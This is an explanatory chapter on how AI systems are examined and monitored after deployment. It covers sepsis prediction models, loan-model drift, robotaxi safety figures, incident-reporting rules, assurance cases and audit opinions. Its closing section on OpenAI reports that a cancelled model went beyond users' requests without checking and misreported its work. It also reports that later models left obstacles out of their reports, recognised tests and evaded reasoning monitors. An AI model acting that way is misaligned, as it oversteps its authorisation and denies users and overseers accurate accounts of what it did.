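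Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can train further on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the old version at every site. When the threshold was set to catch 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version.

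The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or raise many false alarms. On Epic's advice, the researchers excluded from these cases people who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 percent there, although hardly any model could have warned of sepsis so early.

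The reference standard still makes a large difference. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. Across three accepted definitions of sepsis, the number of visits involving sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition used to train the model. It was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall AUC is higher because it includes many people who went home the same day and were easy to rank as low risk. An examiner should ask for the AUC among the patients for whom the hospital wants the alerts.

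### What to monitor

It makes sense for a deployer to write its monitoring plan before launch, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. The nurse's bank could track the applications coming in, the share it refuses, how often staff override the model, and the rate of wrongful refusals in each group. It can measure the first three every day, but wrongful refusals take longer because somebody has to work out what the right decision was.

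Lenders often measure a change in inputs with the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides applicants into groups and compares each group's share at the time of the test, eᵢ, with its share now, aᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose the share of applicants with gaps in their files has risen from 2 to 15 percent, so the share without gaps has fallen from 98 to 85 percent:

(0.15 − 0.02) × ln(0.15 / 0.02) + (0.85 − 0.98) × ln(0.85 / 0.98) = 0.26 + 0.02 = 0.28

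By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, which the bank should investigate. It has to use the original credit files because, after the faulty conversion, the same shift looks like an increase in missed payments, and the bank might conclude that its applicants had become less reliable.

PSI doesn't measure accuracy, so it can be high when the model has not become less accurate and low when the model is inaccurate. From the start, when there was no drift to detect, the model refused 40 percent of eligible applicants with gaps. Chance also affects the index. With ten groups and only 100 recent applicants, it averages about 0.09 even if nothing has changed.

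### Getting the right answers

The bank can measure errors by having loan officers review a random sample of full files each month, as they did before deployment. A hospital that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days has to wait a month to check each prediction. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also checking how well the model predicts an earlier outcome, such as survival for five days. If these predictions get worse, the hospital has an early warning, which it can confirm when the 30-day results arrive.

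Performance is harder to measure when the system changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate, as would 10 of the 900 it didn't flag, so the model's positive predictive value is 40 percent and its sensitivity is 80 percent. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the 40 cases. Because of this treatment, the records show only 20 flagged patients deteriorating, along with the 10 others, and the model appears to have got worse, with a predictive value of 20 percent and a sensitivity of 67 percent.

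*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) discusses several remedies. A hospital can hide the model's output for randomly chosen patients and measure its performance on them. Clinicians' responses to the output then can't affect the measurement, but hiding alerts is hard to justify once they are part of normal care. Tracking deaths or other outcomes doesn't require hiding alerts, but outcomes may also change because of the season or a new treatment.

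Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many cases the extra treatment prevented and adding them back. In the example, adding 20 prevented cases to the 20 observed ones restores the predictive value to 40 percent. The method worked in simulations. It depends on a good estimate of how well the treatment works, and on the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both who got treated and how they fared. It also covers only models that make one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't suit a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

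Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they had fluid cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem but found no noticeable change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that the effect was small.

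### Alarms and withdrawal

Monthly error rates vary by chance, so the bank needs a threshold that separates a real change from noise. Factories have long used control charts for this, with an alarm when a result is more than three standard errors from its usual level. Suppose loan officers review 300 eligible applications a month, and the usual rate of wrongful refusals is 3.74 percent:

0.0374 + 3 × √(0.0374 × 0.9626 / 300) = 0.070

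The bank would therefore expect at most 21 wrongful refusals and raise the alarm at 22. Chance alone would trigger the alarm about once in 35 years. If the true rate rises to 8.55 percent, as it did in the example, the alarm has about an 80 percent chance of going off each month. With only 50 reviews a month, an alarm set the same way would have about a 25 percent chance of detecting that rise each month.

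The bank should also sample extra applicants with gaps and give them their own limit. An alarm achieves nothing unless somebody has to respond to it. The bank's plan might look like this:

| Signal | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.25 | Team that runs the model | Reviews extra files from the groups that have grown |
| 22 or more wrongful refusals in 300 | Head of lending | Has staff decide the affected applications and notifies the vendor |
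| Second alarm in a row, or no explanation within 30 days | Executive with authority over the vendor contract | Withdraws the model until a corrected version passes a new test |
| Any software update | Team that runs the model | Reruns the fixed test cases before the update goes live |

A threat to withdraw the model is credible only if the bank keeps enough trained staff to make decisions without it. The hospitals in Wong and colleagues' study depended on the alerts for patient care, so they couldn't run both versions silently side by side.

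Many deployers also see too few cases to notice a problem on their own. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, propose that hospitals using the same product pool summary results in a shared registry. If one hospital's results are much worse than the others', the cause may be how its staff use the product. For some products that keep adapting after sale, they also suggest periodically rerunning the maker's original test. This is inexpensive and would show whether the software's behaviour had changed, but not whether the hospital's patients had, because the test reuses data from the original patients.

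### Driverless cars and rare harms

For some harms, even a large fleet takes years to produce enough evidence. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The calculation is the one used earlier for test cases without a failure, with each mile as a case and p = 0.0000000109:

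n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, which is the minimum because it assumes no deaths. If the cars' true rate were also 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, measuring it to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

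The blog Driverless Future objects that the human rate should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. There are about 8 percent fewer fatal crashes than deaths, so the required test distance rises to around 300 million miles. This doesn't change the conclusion that nobody can demonstrate a low death rate by test-driving before release.

The robotaxi company Waymo reports that its commercial vehicles have since driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance.

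| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82 percent |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95 percent |

The last row corresponds to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Three is a small number, but even the top of the 95 percent confidence interval, about 0.03 crashes per million miles, is far below the human rate.

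These results don't establish a lower death rate, even though the mileage is close to RAND's 275 million. That figure applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries. RAND's benchmark is also a national average that includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers cars on city streets. And the miles span successive software releases, so not all of them were driven by the version now on the road.

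The choice of human baseline greatly affects the comparison. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. This is much fairer than using a national average, since the human injury-crash rate in its San Francisco baseline is more than three times the rate in its Phoenix baseline. The baseline does not adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

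The baseline for injuries also includes an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police, which Waymo puts at 32 percent of the total. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

A more basic criticism is that the baseline includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober and attentive people drive. Both positions are reasonable because the right baseline depends on the question. Someone deciding whether robotaxis reduce injuries in a city should compare them with the average driver, while a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver needs a comparison with careful drivers. If careful drivers had half the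 average injury-crash rate, Waymo's rate would still be 64 percent lower than theirs.

Waymo selected the outcomes and methods, and it counts only crashes in which something touched its vehicle, so the table would omit a collision between two other cars that a robotaxi caused. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates call the company's data incomplete. But Waymo publishes the mileage and a list of crashes that outsiders can match to federal records, so critics can redo the comparison with a different baseline.

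### Duties to monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance throughout a system's life, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. Both duties will apply to high-risk systems used in hiring and credit from December 2027. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

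Medical device makers have had similar duties for longer. The EU's device regulation requires them to gather data on quality, performance and safety "actively and systematically" (Niemiec, 2022, *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*). They must use the data to update their assessment of benefits and risks, and report their conclusions at intervals that depend on the device's risk class. In the United States, the FDA can order a maker to study a device after sale under Section 522 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. But Coleman and Pencina note that the agency describes this authority as limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

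| Rules | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure |
| EU medical devices | Death, serious deterioration in health or serious threat to public health | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a public health threat |
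| US medical devices | Death, serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred | 30 days for makers; 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| US automated vehicles | Crashes, including many too minor for a police report | Depends on severity |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as injury from loss of control of a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |

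The deadlines generally start when the company learns of the incident, or of its likely link to the product, so a company that searches its logs slowly has longer to report. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false murder tip that one of its models had sent, and a 15-day deadline would have started only then. The tip wouldn't have qualified under SB 53, though, because it injured nobody. Singer and colleagues say California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort the reports.

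Incident reports are also poor at revealing high error rates. When a sepsis model misses a patient, the doctors see that the patient became very ill but may never know that an alert should have gone off. It took a study to find the 1,709 missed cases at Michigan. The nurse's refusal would probably not count as a serious incident under the AI Act, and neither would thousands like it unless they broke discrimination law or another protection of fundamental rights.

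Even when somebody files a report, it may contain too little information to be useful, or the public may not see it. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. The AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. Coleman and Pencina point out that until 2019 the FDA ran a programme that kept many reports of harm from medical devices out of public view. These figures don't measure how many incidents went unreported, which would require an independent count of harm.

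In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that better testing before sale might have caught some of the faults. They also suggest that someone was monitoring the devices, because an unmonitored device is unlikely to be recalled.

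### Lighter entry and stronger surveillance

Coleman and Pencina argue that regulators should monitor unpredictable medical AI after sale rather than review it for longer beforehand. They would focus this monitoring on products that could also cause serious harm. Some faults appear only after months of use, so a longer review would still miss them and would delay useful devices. Driverless cars are the best support for this view. No affordable test could have measured rare injuries before release, and if Waymo's baseline is roughly right, waiting for certainty would have meant about 840 more crashes with injuries.

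The objection is that patients and the public then become the test subjects, usually without being asked. The extent of the harm depends on how quickly monitoring detects the problem. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply to the nurse's bank each month. The rise in the error rate from 3.74 to 8.55 percent means 48 extra wrongful refusals a month. With 300 reviews a month, the alarm takes 1.25 months on average, by which time there have been about 60 extra wrongful refusals. With 50 reviews a month, it takes about four months, and the number rises to about 190. If the system were a sepsis alert, some of the people affected by its errors might die.

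Hospitals don't yet seem ready to take this on. Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025), in *Who moved my scan?*, describe checks after deployment as inconsistent and underdeveloped, with physicians left to find out where a product works and where it raises too many alarms. They call the prevailing attitude "use first, trust later" and warn that it can't continue unmonitored. Coleman and Pencina's registry would be voluntary, and they expect makers to join for fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations. That may work for makers who are confident in their products, but regulators most need to hear from those who aren't.

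The Epic model shows the risk of relying on surveillance alone. Outsiders found the problem and Epic produced a better version, but the study came three years after release. In August 2025, four years after the study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model, according to Wong and colleagues. Some may have tuned it carefully and found that it works for them, but the published evidence doesn't show how many have checked.

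A regulator that wants to allow earlier entry could therefore make it conditional. The provider would have to pay for the monitoring in advance, release the product to a limited number of sites until there are enough results, and agree to an error rate at which sales stop. The case for earlier entry is strongest where testing before release can't answer the question, as with road deaths. It is much weaker for a sepsis model, because a hospital can run the model for six months without showing clinicians its output, which puts no patients at risk.

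## Weighing the evidence and reaching a verdict

If a regulator and a provider have agreed on an error rate at which sales stop, the regulator only has to compare the measured rate with that limit. Most verdicts are harder, since the examiner has to weigh findings about documents, explanations, outputs and error rates, some of which may be good and others bad. Averaging these findings makes no sense, because a high test score can't supply the information in a missing document.

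### Setting out the argument

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top-level claim to sub-claims and the evidence for each. It grew out of the safety cases that British regulators require in dangerous industries. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required the operator of every offshore platform to argue in writing, with evidence, that the platform was safe. Britain's earlier rules had mostly prescribed particular equipment and procedures.

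For the nurse's bank, the top-level claim might be that the bank can rely on its model to decide small loans under its lending policy. This depends on several sub-claims: the data that reach the model match applicants' real credit files, the model wrongly refuses no more than 5 percent of eligible applicants, and the reasons the bank gives are the real ones. Under each sub-claim, the examiner lists the evidence and any doubts, which are specific reasons the evidence might mislead. One doubt about the bank's error rate is that loan officers measured it on past applicants, few of whom had gaps in their files.

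Laying out the argument this way makes gaps easier to see. The bank had a measured error rate but no evidence that its data matched the credit files. An examiner who noticed that gap would have asked how the software prepares the data, and would probably have found the faulty rule.

It also shows how quickly small doubts add up. Suppose the top-level claim needs five sub-claims to be true, and the examiner is 95 percent sure of each. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

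0.95⁵ = 77 percent

Two pieces of evidence support a sub-claim better than one only if they could be wrong for different reasons. The brochure and the test report for Product X relied on the same patients, so they count as one piece of evidence.

An assurance case can become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was riddled with errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway. AI providers will usually write their own assurance cases, and will be tempted in the same way to collect evidence for a conclusion they already hold. An examiner can guard against this by writing down their doubts before reading the provider's answers to them.

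### Four opinions

Financial auditors have a standard way of stating a verdict on mixed evidence. A clean opinion means that the accounts are right in all material respects, with "material" meaning important enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on them. An auditor who can't give a clean opinion chooses one of three others set out in International Standard on Auditing 705, depending on what went wrong and how much of the accounts the problem affects.

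| | Material, but confined to one part | Material, and affects the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows an error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | No opinion |

Someone examining an AI system can use the same scheme. The examiner gives a qualified opinion if the evidence supports the claim except in a stated respect, and an adverse opinion if the claim is wrong in a way that makes the system unfit for its stated use. If too much evidence is missing to justify either conclusion, the examiner gives no opinion.

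A provider with bad results might withhold records to get no opinion instead of an adverse one. A regulator can remove this incentive by treating "no opinion" as a failure to support the claim, with the same consequences as an adverse opinion. This is harsh on a small company that kept poor records, but its users face the same uncertainty as they would if it had withheld them.

Deciding whether a problem is confined takes judgment, and AI examiners lack the settled methods that, as Cotra pointed out, guide financial auditors. Until such methods exist, an examiner should publish the reasons and the underlying counts with the opinion, so that someone with a different view of what is material can reach a different verdict.

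### Whether performance can replace understanding

Specialists disagree about whether a system deserves a clean opinion if it performs well but nobody can say how it works.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, and many plausible theories about why a treatment should work have turned out to be wrong. London thinks that when knowledge of causes is this unreliable, verifying that a system is accurate can matter more than explaining it. *Software as a Medical Device: Regulatory and Market Access Implications*, a handbook for regulatory specialists, gives the example of electroconvulsive therapy, which randomised studies showed to be highly effective for severe depression, although its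 mechanism remains unknown. The handbook says that holding back a much more effective technology only because nobody can explain it also raises ethical problems, and calls a blanket requirement for explainable medical AI "unfounded and potentially harmful".

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), mainly because they distrust the explanations. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which area influenced the model, but not what the model detected there, so the doctor has to guess. They recommend that hospitals rely on rigorous validation.

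Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, also distrusts post-hoc explanations but draws the opposite conclusion. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2019) argues that if people can't trust an explanation of an unreadable model, they should use a model that needs no separate explanation.

Others object to opacity because it can make harm impossible to explain afterwards. Ibrahim and Hudson (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care*, start from the British duty of candour, which requires healthcare providers to tell patients the truth about serious safety incidents. They imagine a 58-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department tired and mildly confused. An AI triage system rates her as low risk for sepsis, so staff see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic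 shock. The system relied heavily on pulse, and her beta-blockers had kept hers from racing. Staff can't find out why the system discounted her confusion, and the vendor won't disclose how the system weighs its inputs.

Ibrahim and Hudson accept that doctors are often uncertain and that human reasoning is partly opaque too. But investigators can question a doctor, whereas the design of some software makes a meaningful explanation impossible. Ibrahim and Hudson want an explanation to cover the main inputs behind the output, the reasoning in medical terms, and the system's known reliability for similar patients.

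The example combines vendor secrecy with an unreadable model, and these problems have different remedies. The secrecy is a failure of transparency, which a regulator or a purchase contract could fix without changing the model. Even if the model were completely unreadable, an examiner could resubmit the woman's record with a faster pulse and see whether her predicted risk rises. Performance evidence would provide her reliability figure if someone had measured the model's errors among patients on beta-blockers. An unreadable model would still prevent her from getting its reasoning in medical terms, which is a real loss but a smaller one than the example suggests.

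Part of the dispute is about whether readable models are less accurate, which depends on the data. Rudin cites a model with three short rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts re-arrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that doctors can read as a set of graphs. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest, a common unreadable method. Both models used tables of meaningful facts. On free text, the hand-written rules in the OncoFlow trial did much worse than a language model.

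*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* argues that language models have ruled out Rudin's choice in many fields, because a decision tree can't replace them. It proposes a compromise for decisions such as eligibility for benefits. A language model would read the documents and suggest facts, such as the applicant's employment status. A Bayesian network, a readable diagram of how facts affect each other's probabilities, would then check those facts for consistency and do the reasoning. An applicant could challenge a particular link in the diagram. But the design is still a proposal, and the paper calls translating ordinary language into the network's variables an unsolved problem.

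People also disagree about how far past performance predicts future performance, and the comparison with drugs is weakest on this point. A pill has the same composition in every hospital, but a model's inputs depend on how each hospital records patient data, and the first Epic sepsis model's performance varied widely between hospitals. Regulators normally require controlled trials before they approve a drug, whereas most AI devices never go through one. Anyone who defends an opaque system by comparing it to a drug should expect to provide evidence of the same quality.

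Reading a model can sometimes expose a fault that testing would miss. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, patients with asthma died less often than other patients because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care. A model trained on these records learns that asthma lowers the risk of death. If a hospital used it to decide who could go home, some patients with asthma might die. The model's predictions would still be correct when tested on more records from the same hospitals, but a doctor who sees on a graph that asthma lowers the predicted risk knows that something is wrong. Reading the model only helps if the fault is in the model, which it wasn't in the nurse's case.

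Finally, it matters whether anyone owes the affected person an explanation. The nurse needs to know why she was refused in order to contest the decision, and both American and European law entitle her to a reason. Patients given a drug with an unknown mechanism can at least hear about its risks and decline it, but the woman in the emergency department didn't choose the triage system. Ibrahim and Hudson want stronger explanations as the possible harm increases. They see little need to explain a program that predicts missed appointments, since its mistakes lead at worst to an inefficient schedule or an unnecessary reminder.

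An examiner can decide for each system whether an unreadable model is acceptable. The provider could show how the best readable alternative performs on the same cases. If the readable model does about as well, the provider has little justification for using the unreadable one in high-stakes decisions. If it does much worse, the examiner may still be able to give a clean opinion, as long as the deployer keeps measuring errors on its own cases and can give people any reasons it owes them. A lender that can't give faithful reasons for its refusals shouldn't get a clean opinion for them, however accurate its model is.

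### A hospital's deterioration alert

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses software that warns nurses when a patient on an adult ward is likely to deteriorate. An examiner reviews version 4 of the software for the period from January to June 2026. The overall claim is that the warnings are fit to help nurses decide which patients a doctor should see first. The maker says that the software catches at least 80 percent of patients who deteriorate and displays the main reason for each warning.

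| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker trained the alert on suitable data | Complete documents for five of six data sources | Who the patients in the sixth source were | Partly supported |
| The displayed reasons are reliable | In 50 repeated cases, the main reason changed 18 times | Whether another explanation method would do better | Contradicted |
| Alerts rarely contain a critical error | None in a random sample of 299 alerts | Whether reviewers overlooked any | Supported |
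| The alert catches at least 80 percent of cases | It caught 144 of 200 | Whether early treatment hid some successes | Contradicted |

To test the reasons, the examiner raised each patient's recorded pulse by one beat per minute and regenerated the explanation. The risk scores barely moved, so the main reason should rarely have changed.

A critical error here means an alert that could lead staff to do something dangerous, such as one that names the wrong patient. By the earlier formula for failure-free samples, 299 alerts without a critical error support a critical-error rate below 1 percent. A sample of alerts can't include patients the software misses, because they produce no alert, so the maker couldn't use this result alone to show that the alert is safe.

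To count the misses, the examiner needs a list of everyone who deteriorated, whether or not the alert went off. The hospital's records contain 200 such patients. The alert caught 144 of them, or 72 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 65 to 78 percent. If its true detection rate were 80 percent, it would catch 144 or fewer only about 0.4 percent of the time, so chance is a poor explanation for the shortfall.

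The maker has a better reply. Some patients may have avoided deterioration because a nurse responded to the alert, and they aren't among the 200. Let x be the number of such patients. For the alert's true sensitivity to be 80 percent,

(144 + x) / (200 + x) = 0.80

so x = 80. The maker would need to show that staff prevented 80 deteriorations, more than a third of the 224 that the alert would then have caught. That isn't impossible, but the file contains no evidence for it. The maker could look for some by running the alert silently on wards that don't yet use it.

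The examiner then has to decide how far the problems spread. Nurses at this hospital still check every patient on their normal rounds, so the alert is an extra safeguard and is useful even at 72 percent. The examiner therefore gives a qualified opinion:

> The evidence supports using version 4 on adult wards in addition to normal nursing checks, with three reservations. It caught 72 percent of patients who deteriorated, below the claimed 80 percent. The reasons it displays are unreliable. The maker has not documented one of its six sources of training data.

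A stricter examiner could argue that catching patients is the whole purpose of the product, so failing the 80 percent claim deserves an adverse opinion. That would be right if the hospital had cut back its nursing rounds because it trusted the claim, since the 56 missed patients would then have had less protection. If the hospital had kept records only of patients with alerts, nobody could count the missed patients, and the examiner would have to decline to give an opinion.

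The opinion could also change if the misses were concentrated in one group. Suppose 50 of the 200 patients were taking beta-blockers, and the alert caught 20 of them (40 percent) but 124 of the other 150 (83 percent). The maker could then exclude patients on beta-blockers from the intended use, and the hospital could monitor them another way. The examiner would still need new cases to confirm the 83 percent, because anyone who divides 200 patients in enough ways will find some group for which the alert does badly by chance. If staff often don't know which drugs a patient takes, the exclusion wouldn't work and an adverse opinion would be more appropriate.

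With a readable model, a doctor might have seen how much the score depended on pulse, thought of beta-blockers, and caught this weakness before launch. Breaking the results down by medication also reveals it, but only after the alert has missed 30 of these patients.

To get a clean opinion, the maker would have to document the sixth data source, fix or remove the displayed reasons, and either improve the alert or lower its claimed sensitivity. It can't lower the claim to 65 percent and cite the same 200 patients, because it would be choosing that figure after seeing the result. If the alert's true sensitivity is 72 percent, a new test would need about 280 patients who deteriorated to have an 80 percent chance of supporting the lower claim. If the maker lowered the alarm cutoff instead, it would have to test the alert again at the new setting.

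The examiner's opinion changes nothing on the wards until the hospital acts on it. Here the hospital could immediately hide the displayed reasons, forbid any reduction in nursing rounds, and set the maker a deadline for the missing documents. If the maker pays the examiner, the hospital should look at the counts before accepting the milder opinion.

### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, test results led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a frontier model due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Researchers who tested the model internally had raised concerns about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

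The tests found that the model tended to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back, and that it didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it tells users about its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models. The two faults are worse together because a false report could keep a user from learning for weeks that an agent had deleted files without permission.

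OpenAI itself decided to cancel the release, but it is less clear who inside the company made the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards for the most capable models, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI may have handled GPT-6.1 Astra differently. By August 2026 it considered its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

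In either case, no outside forum made OpenAI explain itself or imposed the consequence, so this was self-restraint more than accountability in Bovens's sense. A company with that discretion can also choose to go ahead with a release. Jackson gives OpenAI a fair bit of credit for the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product.

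Outsiders could check very little. The IANS account, which draws on The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, includes Jain's description of the faults but no scores, number of test cases or pass mark. Much more is public about the previous model, which OpenAI released earlier that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its code or a broken search tool. It also has sections on outside alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute.

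System cards and SB 53's transparency reports are published when a model is released, so a cancelled model requires neither, and the public may learn least about the models that do worst in testing. An outside examiner would have to decline to give an opinion on GPT-6.1 Astra. Still, the cancellation is some evidence that the faults were real, because OpenAI gave up a product launch. It is weaker evidence of how serious they were, since the company may also have gained a reputation for caution.

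The missing scores became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. The new models may be far more honest than the cancelled one and only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted a fault in November that it had rejected in September.

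GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that evaluations become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores indicate that OpenAI is losing ground. Outsiders could compare OpenAI's two decisions if it published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests and the pass mark it applied each time.
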